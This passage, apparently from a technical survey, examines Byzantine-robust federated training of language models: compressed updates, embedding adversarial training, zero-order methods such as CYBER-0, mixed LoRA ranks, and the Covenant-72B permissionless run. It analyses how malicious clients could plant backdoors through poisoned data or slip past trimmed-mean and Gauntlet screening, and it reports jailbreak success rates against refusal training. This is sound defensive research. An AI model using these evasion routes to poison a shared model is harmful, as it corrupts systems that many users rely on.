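$$\mathbb{E}[\kappa'] \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)^4\,\kappa \;+\; \tau\,\frac{d}{k}\cdot\frac{\|\bar m\|^2}{V}.$$

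Here $\epsilon$ is the small distortion of distances, $\tau$ is a constant between 1 and 3, $\bar m$ is the honest mean, and $V$ is the smallest spread among any $n-f$ of the updates.

The second term, which comes from errors in expanding the sketch, makes "robust-compatible" weaker than it sounds. These errors occur even without attackers. At tenfold compression, with a spread equal to the squared length of the mean and $\tau = 1$, the term adds 10 to a coefficient that would be at least 1/3 for 3 Byzantine clients among 15. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the bound gets looser as clients agree more. If honest clients agree completely, $V$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The larger coefficient also raises the error that remains after training, an increase that does not occur in the theorem for RoSDHB.

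The sketches worked fairly well in tests. On CIFAR-10 with 3 of 15 clients malicious, accuracy with the trimmed mean fell from 63.8% without an attack to 56.1% under the worst of six attacks at tenfold compression. At fiftyfold compression, it fell from 61.7% to 54.2%. Top-k lost more accuracy under attack at tenfold compression, falling from 59.6% to 47.6%, but Xia and colleagues do not describe using error feedback with it. Privacy protection in these tests was negligible because the privacy parameter was above 300. Lower values give stronger protection, and common targets are in the single digits.

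Short sketches also reduce the work of running a defence on encrypted updates, which would let a federation inspect updates without revealing their contents. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) splits this work between two servers. Compression reduced communication by a factor of 17 and computation by a factor of 25 to 35.

### Applying this to language models

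The noise calculations don't depend on the type of model, so the same problem arises with language models. The solutions are harder to transfer, partly because of memory. The table shows how much memory RoSDHB would need with 20 clients and four bytes per number. For the adapter, this excludes the frozen model.

| Stored vectors | All weights of an 8-billion-parameter model | 20-million-parameter adapter |
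| --- | --- | --- |
| Each client, RoSDHB | 64 GB | 160 MB |
| Each client, Byz-DASHA-PAGE | 128 GB | 320 MB |
| Server, one momentum vector per client | 640 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Server, total by Gupta and colleagues' count | 1,344 GB | 3.4 GB |

A server can easily store the momentum for 20 adapters, and a well-equipped one could spread 640 GB over several machines. But storage grows with the number of clients, and for the half million clients in the 2016 federated averaging experiment, even the adapter momentum would fill 40 TB.

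Adapter training, where compression is easiest, also needs it least. At two bytes per parameter and 1 MB per second, uploading the adapter takes 40 seconds, which may be acceptable without compression. Uploading all 8 billion parameters takes more than four hours, and sending only one in 100 would cut that to less than three minutes. Full-model training therefore gains the most from compression, but it also needs the most memory on the server.

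RoSDHB's theory assumes that clients compute a full gradient and send it without training locally, whereas federated fine-tuning usually involves several local steps on small batches. The photograph experiments did use small batches, but Gupta and colleagues leave the theory for both small batches and local steps to future work. SparseLoCo, a compression method designed for many local steps, has been used in a real training run of a 72-billion-parameter model with untrusted participants.

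RoSDHB also sends the mask to all clients in every round. If only 3 of 10 clients take part, as in several of the language model experiments, the server needs a rule for handling the outdated momentum of the other seven.

With LoRA, if the server scales the surviving changes to both $B$ and $A$ by 100, the product of these changes, which is part of the update, contains entries scaled by 10,000. Freezing $A$, as FFA-LoRA does, avoids this because the update then depends linearly on $B$. Applying momentum before multiplying the factors would also reduce the noise. *FedSRD* (2025) rebuilds each client's factors from sparse changes and averages their products, which avoids cross terms but does not guard against Byzantine clients.

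No published work appears to test RoSDHB, Byz-DASHA-PAGE or Fed-DPRoC on a large language model. The closest experiment is in *Thermo-FL* (Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues, 2026), which combines sparse LoRA updates with a robust server. The method is designed for small devices that overheat. As a device gets hotter, it trains fewer LoRA layers and sends a smaller share of its update. This makes honest clients harder to compare, because their updates differ in density as well as content.

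The server first removes updates of abnormal length, then checks the directions of the rest, taking into account which coordinates each client sent. It limits the size of the remaining values before averaging them. If two clients independently chose one coordinate in 100 from a 20-million-parameter adapter, they would share only about 2,000 of the 200,000 coordinates each sent, leaving little data for comparing their directions. Milder compression would leave more overlap.

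Shrestha and colleagues report that their method was the most accurate of those they compared on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both with and without attacks. They describe its results on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, as competitive. The attacks included reversed and enlarged updates, random noise, and tampering with which coordinates a client sends. The attacks did not include training on harmful answers, which several classical defences missed even without compression.

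## Robust training on clients with little memory and compute

Compression shortens the upload, but the client still has to compute the update, which can be the harder part with a large language model. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute a gradient, keeps the model's intermediate results (its activations) in memory, and training also stores the gradient and the optimizer's running averages. According to *Sample-Adaptive Zeroth-Order Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning can need up to 12 times as much memory as running the model. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so training all of it could need 192 GB. LoRA saves most of the memory used for gradients and the optimizer, but clients still have to store activations.

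Pang and colleagues list clients' limited computing power among the new challenges of federated language models. Yet their own method, FedEAT, requires more computation from clients to make the finished model more robust to altered inputs. CYBER-0, also from 2025, greatly reduces clients' computation and protects the training itself from Byzantine clients.

### Why perturb embeddings instead of words

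Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to make it fail. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The inner step searches for the small change $\delta$ to the input $x$ that raises the loss the most. The outer step then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower that loss.

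In an image, $\delta$ can be a slight change in brightness, and the gradient shows which pixels to change. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because an attacker can only swap or add whole tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, and finding a good one requires running the model on thousands of candidates.

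A language model begins by turning each token into a vector, called its embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues add a small vector $\delta_i$ to each embedding and limit its length to $\epsilon$. Because vectors vary continuously, the attack can follow the gradient. Finding one adversarial example this way takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes. R2D2, an earlier method that searches over tokens, takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. On the same type of GPU, R2D2 took about 6.1 seconds per training example, and the embedding method took 0.05 seconds.

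Although the perturbed vectors usually match no real word, training on them helped against real-text attacks in tests by Xhonneux and colleagues. They trained models to refuse harmful requests and then attacked them with PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained on perturbed embeddings and 40% of the time against the R2D2 version. The same fine-tuning without perturbations did not protect the one model they tried it on. But PAIR still often succeeded against two other models after embedding training, and the tests used only 40 harmful requests.

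*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) partly explains why training on perturbed embeddings can also protect a model against attacks on its input. The paper proves a bound on the error of a simplified transformer that solves regression problems while its input is under attack. The bound falls as training allows larger perturbations of the embeddings. Real language models are much more complicated, so the result makes this transfer plausible but does not guarantee it.

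### How FedEAT works and what it costs

Pang and colleagues' method, FedEAT, moves this training onto the clients of a federation. Each client turns a prompt from its own data into embeddings, perturbs them by gradient ascent, and trains on the perturbed version with the original answer. The server combines the results with the geometric median. FedEAT perturbs ordinary instructions so that small changes in wording don't change the model's answer, whereas the method of Xhonneux and colleagues teaches refusals.

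An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. A client that first takes ten steps to find the perturbation needs eleven of each. Pang and colleagues mention "multiple iterations" but don't say how many. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a single attack step, which needs only two forward and two backward passes. The resulting robustness was similar, but the trade-off between robustness and usefulness was slightly worse. Neither version saves memory, because the attack relies on backpropagation.

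The objective printed in the FedEAT paper seems to contain an error. For embeddings $z$, it is

$$\min_\theta\Bigl(\mathcal{L}(f(z),y)\;-\;\lambda\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(f(z+\delta),y)\Bigr).$$

Because of the minus sign, a high loss on perturbed inputs improves the score. With $\lambda=1$, a model with a loss of 1 on the original input and 1.2 on the perturbed input scores −0.2. A model that fails badly under attack, with losses of 1 and 5, scores −4, which counts as better because lower scores are better. The algorithm in the same paper instead lowers the loss on the perturbed input by gradient descent, as in standard adversarial training. It also leaves out the loss on the original input, so it doesn't use $\lambda$. If the experiments followed the algorithm, the sign error did not affect them.

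### What the FedEAT results show

Pang and colleagues trained four models on a public set of instructions with answers by GPT-4. They tested each model on four language tasks, using fixed sets of original and altered sentences. Some alterations produced nonsense, such as changing "eating only fruit for dinner" in a question to "eating precisely advance for dinner".

The table gives the average share of correct answers that became wrong after the alteration, so lower is better. It leaves out the smallest model, Gemma, which answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question and so scored a meaningless zero on three of the four tasks.

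| Training | Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federated averaging | 0.259 | 0.150 | 0.176 |
| Adversarial training only | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.164 |
| Geometric median only | 0.256 | 0.170 | 0.169 |
| Both (FedEAT) | 0.252 | 0.166 | 0.144 |

The comparison tests the two components separately. Adversarial training alone was as inconsistent as the geometric median alone, helping Zephyr a little and making Mistral worse. The paper's main results include only Phi-3 and Zephyr, and the Mistral figures are in the appendix. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs, so differences of 0.01 could be due to chance.

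The measure is also misleading because it ignores how many answers were correct before the alteration. Multiplying each task's accuracy by the share of correct answers that stayed correct gives the proportion of questions a model got right both before and after the alteration, provided that Pang and colleagues measured both figures on the same questions. Averaged over the four tasks, FedEAT raised this proportion from 51.4% to 56.4% for Mistral, barely changed it for Zephyr (59.8% to 60.1%), and lowered it from 56.9% to 55.9% for Phi-3. Mistral gained the most because its accuracy on the original questions had risen, even though the first measure made it appear the most harmed by FedEAT.

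The experiments also do not test the geometric median against malicious clients, which it was designed to withstand, because the threat model includes only an attacker who alters the trained model's inputs.

### Estimating a gradient without backpropagation

A client can avoid backpropagation by measuring how the loss changes when it shifts the parameters slightly. This is zero-order optimization. The client takes a random direction $z$ of length 1, moves all $d$ parameters a small distance $\mu$ along it, and measures the loss $F$. It then does the same in the opposite direction. The two-point estimate of the gradient is $g\,z$, where

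$$g = d\;\frac{F(w+\mu z)-F(w-\mu z)}{2\mu}.$$

Suppose the true gradient is $(3, 1, -2, 4)$ and the direction is $(½, ½, ½, ½)$. The loss has a slope of 3 along this direction, so $g = 4 \times 3 = 12$ and the estimate is $(6, 6, 6, 6)$. This estimate is far from the true gradient, but the average of the estimates over all directions equals it. For small $\mu$, the expected squared error is $d-1$ times the squared length of the gradient. Random sparsification has the same expected squared error when a client sends only one coordinate.

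Fine-tuning a model with hundreds of millions of parameters can succeed despite this noise, which would be expected to prevent training at that size. This is probably because the loss of a pretrained model curves sharply in only a few directions, and noise in the flat directions does little harm. *FeedSign* (Cai, Chen and Zhu, 2025) uses a bound in which the harm from noise depends on the number of sharply curved directions instead of on the number of parameters, $d$.

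The client doesn't need to store $z$ either. It can generate the direction from a random seed one number at a time, shift each parameter in place, and shift it back after measuring the loss. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) calculates that memory use is up to 24 times lower than with ordinary backpropagation. That factor falls to 5 if backpropagation discards some activations and recomputes them later, and to about 2 for some model sizes.

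### CYBER-0 step by step

CYBER-0 combines zero-order estimates with robust aggregation. Egger, Bakshi and Bitar (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, give every participant the same random seed at the start. In its simplest form, one round runs as follows:

1. The server and all clients generate the same $\nu$ random directions from the seed.
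2. Each client measures the change in its own loss along each direction and sends the resulting $\nu$ numbers.
3. The server applies a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, to these short lists of numbers.
4. The server sends back the $\nu$ combined numbers.
5. Every participant multiplies them by the directions and updates its copy of the model.

With 64 directions and four bytes per number, a client uploads 256 bytes per round. A full update of an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is 16 GB, or about 62 million times as much. The download is equally small, since each client can rebuild the new model itself.

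The server could instead rebuild each client's full gradient estimate and apply the robust rule to that. But many robust rules would then produce a vector that no combination of the shared directions can express. Egger and colleagues illustrate this with two directions, $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, and three clients:

| Client | Numbers sent | Rebuilt vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 0 | (2, 2, 0) |
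| 2 | 0, −1 | (0, −1, −1) |
| 3 | 4, −4 | (4, 0, −4) |
| Trimmed mean | 2, −1 | (2, 0, −1) |

The trimmed mean of the numbers is $(2,-1)$, which stands for the vector $(2,1,-1)$. The trimmed mean of the rebuilt vectors is $(2,0,-1)$. No pair of numbers can produce this vector, so the server would have to send the whole vector or project it back, which adds noise.

Applying robust aggregation directly to the numbers also saves the server computation and limits an attacker to influencing the model along the directions drawn for that round. With a single direction, the server only has to compare one number from each client. Small errors can still add up over many rounds, but they can't add up over millions of coordinates within a round, as they can when the server takes the median of full updates.

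### Tests with Byzantine clients

Egger and colleagues first compared their method, CYBER-0, with robust rules on full gradients, using a simple digit classifier and 40 clients, 10 of them Byzantine. With the trimmed mean, accuracy under the worst attack was 69.9% for CYBER-0 and 41.7% for full gradients. With nearest-neighbour mixing added, both scored about 59%, partly because this comparison included attacks designed against the mixing. Mixing also reduced CYBER-0's accuracy from 71.2% to 59.2% when attackers reversed the sign of the honest clients' average, although the paper describes mixing as a uniform improvement against such standard attacks.

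The language tests used RoBERTa-large (about 355 million parameters) and 12 clients with moderately different data, three of them Byzantine. Each client sent a single number per round, and the server combined these numbers using the trimmed mean. The table shows percentage accuracy on sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (SNLI) and question topics (TREC).

| Attack | SST-2 | SNLI | TREC |
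| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.9 | 84.3 | 94.7 |
| ALIE (stays near the honest average) | 93.3 | 80.8 | 93.3 |
| Scaled reversal, tuned against the rule | 91.7 | 78.4 | 91.7 |
| Plain sign reversal | 91.6 | 76.1 | 87.7 |
| Tailored to the trimmed mean | 92.1 | 80.0 | 92.2 |

The worst attack lowered accuracy by about 1 point on SST-2, 8 on SNLI and 7 on TREC. These figures are based on the highest accuracies reached during training, averaged over three runs, so the final models may have been somewhat worse. In a separate test with 16 clients, going from two Byzantine clients to four made almost no difference, but six caused a noticeable drop.

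The theory applies only loosely to these experiments, which used one direction. One convergence theorem requires the number of directions to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Another avoids this by assuming that the loss can't change too quickly, but it would still require at least about 1,100 directions for 9 honest clients, 20,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure.

All the attacks in the language tests manipulated the numbers that clients send. A client trying to plant a backdoor could instead follow the protocol exactly but measure its loss on poisoned examples. Its number would often fall within the range of honest clients' numbers, so the trimmed mean would keep it. The server receives so little information in each round that it would probably have to compare clients over many rounds to detect a pattern.

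### No test on a large model under attack

Egger and colleagues later presented the method as FedByZO at ICML 2025. That version's title, *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Scalable Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, suggests larger models than the one in these tests, RoBERTa-large, which is small by present standards and classifies text instead of generating it. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, from June 2025, also tested robust aggregation of zero-order estimates, again on RoBERTa-large and SST-2.

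FeedSign has been tested on a much bigger model, though without attackers. Each client sends only one bit, indicating whether the loss rises or falls along the shared direction. The server follows the majority and moves the model a fixed distance. On OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, FeedSign averaged 66.1 over 11 tasks, compared with 72.5 for ordinary non-federated fine-tuning and 53.3 for the model before fine-tuning.

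For the language tests with one Byzantine client out of five, Cai and colleagues switched to OPT-125M, which is about 100 times smaller. On SST-2, FeedSign scored 83.2% and plain averaging of the clients' numbers scored 79.0%. But the Byzantine client attacked the two methods differently, reversing its vote in FeedSign and sending a random number in the other. Several tasks were also too hard for the small model to give informative results. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, FeedSign scored 66.4, below the model's 69.0 before training.

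A small minority can still decide a majority vote if honest votes are noisy. Suppose 22 honest clients each vote correctly 55% of the time. Correct votes then outnumber wrong ones by 2.2 on average, so three attackers who know the right answer and vote against it would push the model backward on average. In an image test with 25 clients, FeedSign withstood two attackers, but its convergence worsened with three.

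FeedSign could work with secure aggregation because the server needs only the sum of the votes. The protocol would have to verify that each hidden vote is +1 or −1. Otherwise, a malicious client could send −1,000 undetected.

### Less memory, more computation

Zero-order training saves memory and bandwidth but needs many more steps. Egger and colleagues ran 20,000 rounds for SST-2 and SNLI and 40,000 for TREC, with only 512 training examples in total. With one direction per round and four bytes per number, each client uploads only 80 KB over 20,000 rounds. But if each round took one second, including the wait for the slowest client, those rounds would take more than five and a half hours.

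Zero-order training is less favourable in computation. Each round needs two forward passes and no backward pass. A backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 20,000 zero-order rounds require as much from each client as roughly 13,300 ordinary training steps. Fine-tuning on so few examples would normally need far fewer steps. Using more directions per round does not reduce the total work, because in tests with one, two, four and eight directions, accuracy stayed about the same when the number of rounds fell in proportion.

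Later methods have narrowed this gap but not closed it. *Efficient Zeroth-Order Federated Finetuning of Language Models on Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) halves the computation of earlier federated zero-order methods but still needs more computation than backpropagation does. *Sample-Adaptive Zeroth-Order Post-Training* (October 2026) still describes noise as what limits how fast such methods converge. Zero-order training therefore suits a client with little memory and plenty of time. It is less suitable for a client with a slow processor, and even the version that uses the least memory has to hold the whole model.

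### Clients with different LoRA ranks

A compromise is to keep backpropagation and let each client choose a LoRA rank that its hardware can handle. A client that chooses a low rank can lose accuracy, however. In *Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems without federation and found that raising the rank from 8 to 256 improved accuracy from 70.3% to 74.1% but enlarged the update from 13 MB to 416 MB.

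Lowering the adapter's rank saves much more communication than memory. At rank 256, the adapter, its gradient and the two running averages kept by a common optimizer take about 1.7 GB. Going down to rank 8 saves nearly all of that, but the frozen model still needs 16 GB, and the activations hardly shrink. A client that can't run backpropagation at rank 256 often can't at rank 8 either.

Different ranks also complicate averaging, because the clients' factors have different shapes. HetLoRA fills the missing rows and columns with zeros. *SDFLoRA* (2026) argues that this dilutes useful updates from low-rank clients. FLoRA's stacking works with any mix of ranks, but in Wu and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B it required 580 MB of communication per client per round, compared with 109 MB for the other methods.

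FlexLoRA has a less obvious problem that Wu and colleagues call rank collapse. After averaging the products, its server gives each client as many of the largest components as the client's rank allows. Suppose three clients have ranks 8, 16 and 32. All three train the first 8 components. Only the last client trains components 17 to 32, but the server still divides their sum by three. If local training leaves those components unchanged, they shrink to a third of their size each round, and to 0.4% of their original size after five rounds. Local training can offset some of this loss, but in the experiments nearly all of the combined update ended up in the components that every client shared.

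The proposed remedy, raFLoRA, divides each component by the number of clients that trained it. The table shows accuracy in percent, with 100 clients across five ranks and 10 taking part in each round.

| Test | FlexLoRA | raFLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images (CIFAR-100) | 84.0 | 86.6 |
| News topics, RoBERTa-base | 63.1 | 64.8 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 40.2 | 41.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4 | 59.1 |
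| Commonsense, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 81.2 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains are about as large as the variation between runs. Rank collapse clearly changes the structure of the update, but restoring the lost components improved accuracy only slightly on the largest model tested.

raFLoRA could also help attackers. In the example with three clients, only the rank-32 client trains components 17 to 32, and raFLoRA gives its update full weight there instead of a third. With Wu and colleagues' settings, about 68% of rounds include at most two clients with the highest rank, and no aggregation rule can tolerate a Byzantine client among two. A malicious client could claim to have enough memory for the highest rank, since the server can't inspect its hardware. Wu and colleagues added noise only to the data of clients with the lowest rank, which never train the vulnerable components.

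In *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026), clients train only $B$, as in FFA-LoRA, but replace the frozen random $A$ from time to time. The noise from the random projection depends on the rank, so clients with different ranks use different learning rates. Like zero-order training, the method confines each update to a few random directions, but it still requires backpropagation.

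### Comparing clients of different ranks

Robust aggregation needs to compare clients, but there is no meaningful distance between a rank-8 LoRA factor and a rank-64 one. The server can compare the products of the factors instead, because, as *RBLA+* (2026) points out, adapters of different ranks represent changes to the same full matrix. The trace formula for comparing LoRA products also works with unequal ranks, so a server can run Krum on such clients without building the full matrices. It first has to convert all updates to the same LoRA scale, because identical factors represent different updates if one client scales its product by 2 and another by 1.

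Honest clients that train at low rank can be mistaken for attackers. Suppose the ideal update has four components of sizes 4, 2, 1 and 1, so its squared length is 22. A client limited to rank 1 can express only the largest component and misses 6 of the 22, or 27% of the squared length. Two honest clients with identical data would therefore send different updates if their ranks differed. This increases the spread among honest updates, which weakens every guarantee based on that spread. A distance-based aggregation rule may also discard the low-rank clients first if most of the others have higher ranks.

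*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* tries to avoid the problem by comparing only the singular values of each client's $A$, which are the sizes of its components. Its score combines the share held by the largest few with the entropy, which measures how evenly the sizes are spread. The paper describes this score as independent of the matrices' dimensions. Its tests mixed two types of small image network.

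With different LoRA ranks, however, the entropy does depend on size, because it can't exceed the logarithm of the rank, which is 1.4 for rank 4 and 4.2 for rank 64. A low-rank client could therefore stand out because of its rank alone. The singular values also don't capture direction, so a client can reverse its update by changing the sign of $A$ or $B$ without changing them.

### An old problem at a larger scale

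Jiang and colleagues say that weak client hardware is a problem inherited from classical federated learning. In classical systems, a server could often leave out devices that were too slow or give them a smaller network. Leaving clients out does more harm with large language models, because far fewer clients can take part in ordinary training.

Limited memory also favours attackers. An honest client needs enough memory to train the model, while a Byzantine client can make up an update without training. Suppose a federation has 16 honest clients and 4 Byzantine ones. If 12 of the honest clients can't run backpropagation and drop out, half of the remaining clients are Byzantine, and no robust rule can give a guarantee.

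Larger models make some defences harder to use, particularly those that run on the clients. A client that can barely train the model can't also run eleven forward and eleven backward passes. The server could take over part of this work by running adversarial training on its own collection of harmful requests after the federated rounds, much like the repair that Ye and colleagues tested. It couldn't perturb private prompts as FedEAT does, because it has no access to them.

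Robust aggregation does not have this problem. CYBER-0 reduces the resources it requires from both the clients and the server, and would let those 12 honest clients take part if they had enough memory to run the model. It is still unknown whether CYBER-0 would protect a model with billions of parameters.

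## Covenant-72B: pre-training with untrusted participants

In the tests described so far, the researchers chose or simulated the clients. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run that anyone with enough hardware could join without approval. The clients trained a 72.7-billion-parameter language model from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens of mostly public web text. They coordinated through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own digital token.

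Covenant-72B is the largest test so far of whether untrusted participants can train a language model together. It used Gauntlet, a screening system that checks whether a client's contribution improves the model, instead of Krum or another classical robust rule. The screening worked well enough to produce a competent model, but nobody has reported deliberately attacking Gauntlet to see what it would miss.

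### One training round

The training method, SparseLoCo, builds on a 2023 method called DiLoCo, in which clients also take many local steps before they communicate. One round runs as follows:

1. Each client starts from the shared model $\theta$ and takes 30 training steps on its assigned part of the dataset. A step uses 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a client processes about 11.8 million tokens per round.
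2. The client subtracts its new model $\theta_r$ from the shared one. The result, $\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r$, is called a pseudo-gradient. It is the client's update with the sign reversed.
3. The client adds what it left out in earlier rounds, compresses the sum to $\widehat\Delta_r$, and uploads it to online storage that all the others can read.
4. A validator, which is a participant that monitors the others, selects up to 20 of these submissions.
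5. Every client downloads the selected submissions, averages them, and updates its own copy of the model.

With $R$ selected submissions, the last step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\widehat\Delta_r .$$

For most of the run, $\alpha$ was 1. Without compression, this would be exactly federated averaging with equal weights. Late in the run, when the loss stopped improving, the team lowered $\alpha$ to 0.65.

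No server computes the average. Because the submissions are public, any client can check the result, and a dishonest validator can affect the model only through the submissions it chooses and the checkpoints it provides.

### How the compression works

Each client divides its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and keeps the 64 largest in each block. It sends each kept value in 2 bits and its position in the block in 12 bits, since $2^{12}=4096$. A block therefore takes $64 \times 14 = 896$ bits. Sending all 4,096 values at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much, which matches the ratio that Lidin and colleagues report. Sending them at the two bytes per value used elsewhere in this field would take 73 times as much.

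The positions take up six times as much space as the values. In theory, about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, raising the compression ratio to about 219. The team decided against this because the encoding took too much extra work.

For the whole model, one submission is about 2 GB instead of 291 GB. The report gives an average communication time of 70 seconds per round, after 20 minutes of computing, so clients spent about 94.5% of their time training. It gives the connection limits as 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, which is too slow for 70 seconds. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB would take almost two and a half minutes, and downloading the submissions of 16 other clients would take more than eight. The 70 seconds would be roughly right if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast.

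The leftovers from step 3 are a form of error feedback, but the client shrinks them by 5% every round. If a parameter needed to change by 1 each round and the client sent that change only after 64 rounds, it would have saved up about 19 instead of 64. The report's claim that error feedback avoids losing information is therefore only partly true. The shrinking also limits how much very old information can affect the model.

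SparseLoCo combines existing techniques. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* mentions an earlier method, CocktailSGD, that also sent fewer values and fewer bits per value when fine-tuning models with up to 20 billion parameters. The new element in Covenant-72B was using such heavy compression with unvetted clients.

### How Gauntlet scores a client

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced Gauntlet and used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The main test is simple. The validator measures the model's loss on some text, applies a scaled-down version of one client's pseudo-gradient, and measures the loss again:

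$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_r, D).$$

Here $D$ is a small random sample of the training data and $\beta$ is smaller than the learning rate. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the client scores 0.002. If the client's pseudo-gradient raises the loss, the score is negative.

These scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a client that behaves the same way. Gauntlet therefore uses them only to rank the clients tested in the same round. It feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, which gradually builds an estimate of how good each client is. This also means the validator doesn't have to test every client each round. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, it tested five per round.

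A client could try to earn rewards without training, by copying someone else's submission or by registering several times and sending the same submission under each registration. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each client its own data and calculates the LossScore on that data as well as on random data. Training on the assigned data should improve the loss more there than on random data. Suppose an honest client scores 0.003 on its assigned data and 0.002 on random data. A second client that copies this submission should score about the same on its own assigned data as on random data, because neither set was used to produce the submission. Gauntlet tracks how often a client does better on its assigned data and multiplies the client's rating by the result.

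The validator runs faster checks on more clients. It looks for late, missing or badly formatted submissions, and compares a few parameters from the client's model with its own to see whether the client is out of sync. In the 2025 run, a difference of more than about three updates counted as a failure. Each failure cut one factor of the client's score by a quarter, so four in a row would cut that factor by 68%.

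The final score determines both the client's pay and whether its submissions enter the average. In the 2025 run, pay grew with the square of the difference between the client's score and the lowest score, to discourage people from splitting their hardware among many identities. If scores were proportional to hardware, one client with ten GPUs would earn ten times as much as ten clients with one GPU each combined.

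### A plain average after the screening

After choosing the submissions, the system averages them with equal weights. In 2025, Lidin and colleagues considered classical robust rules but argued that many of the more sophisticated ones add a lot of overhead or slow down training. They instead scaled each submission to the same length, so that a client can't dominate the average by sending huge values. They expected honest clients to send updates of similar length because they all train on similar data. In simulations with only honest clients, the scaling didn't slow down training.

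The 72-billion-parameter run used a variant that scales submissions relative to their median length. This limits the damage from one client, but it does not make the average $(f,\kappa)$-robust. Suppose 19 honest clients all send the same vector $g$ and one Byzantine client sends $-g$. The average is $0.9g$, while any robust rule would return $g$ because the honest clients agree. If the Byzantine client instead pushes in another fixed direction every round, its contributions add up to one full-length update after 20 rounds.

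Compression would have made a classical robust aggregation rule hard to use anyway. Each client chooses which 1 in 64 values to send, so even similar updates look different.

Unlike classical rules, the loss test doesn't need an honest majority. If 15 of 20 clients sent pseudo-gradients that made the model worse, Krum could fail completely, but a validator that tested all 20 could still identify the five good ones. But Gauntlet doesn't test every client in every round. If it tested 5 of 25 clients at random, a client with a good rating would have an 80% chance of avoiding the test in any round. Even a bad result might not remove that client immediately, because the rating depends on many earlier rounds.

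Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a client's malicious behaviour might not show up in the scores, or might do harm once before its score falls. Their example of the second risk is a single enormous submission, which the scaling should prevent. Scaling doesn't protect against harmful behaviour that the loss test can't detect.

### Who took part, and how good the model is

The run began on 12 September 2025. A mean of 24.4 clients submitted a pseudo-gradient each round, and 16.9 of these submissions were used in the average. The report doesn't break down the other 7.5 or so, which could include attempts to cheat, technical faults and weak submissions. The reward system attracted more clients than the run needed, so a replacement was usually available when one left. Participation still fell low enough at one point that the team had to extend the training schedule.

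At least 70 different IDs contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants, because an ID can change owners. But one owner can also register several IDs, so the real number could be lower than 70.

The table compares the finished base model with two earlier models trained over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, whose organisers approved each participant in advance. It also includes two models trained in ordinary data centres. The figures are accuracy in percent.

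| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 10B | 40B | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Training tokens | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
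| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B scores far above the other two internet-trained models and close to the data-centre models. Scale explains part of its lead, since it was trained with roughly eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1. But scale can't explain all of it, because Psyche Consilience is four times as large as INTELLECT-1 and did worse on all four tests, scoring about the same as random guessing on MMLU.

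The lead over K2 and Llama 2 on MMLU came from the last stage of training, when clients switched to about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality data, including instructions. This raised the score from 62.5 to 67.1. Llama 2 is also an old baseline, released in 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that people would have been happy with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it seems a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

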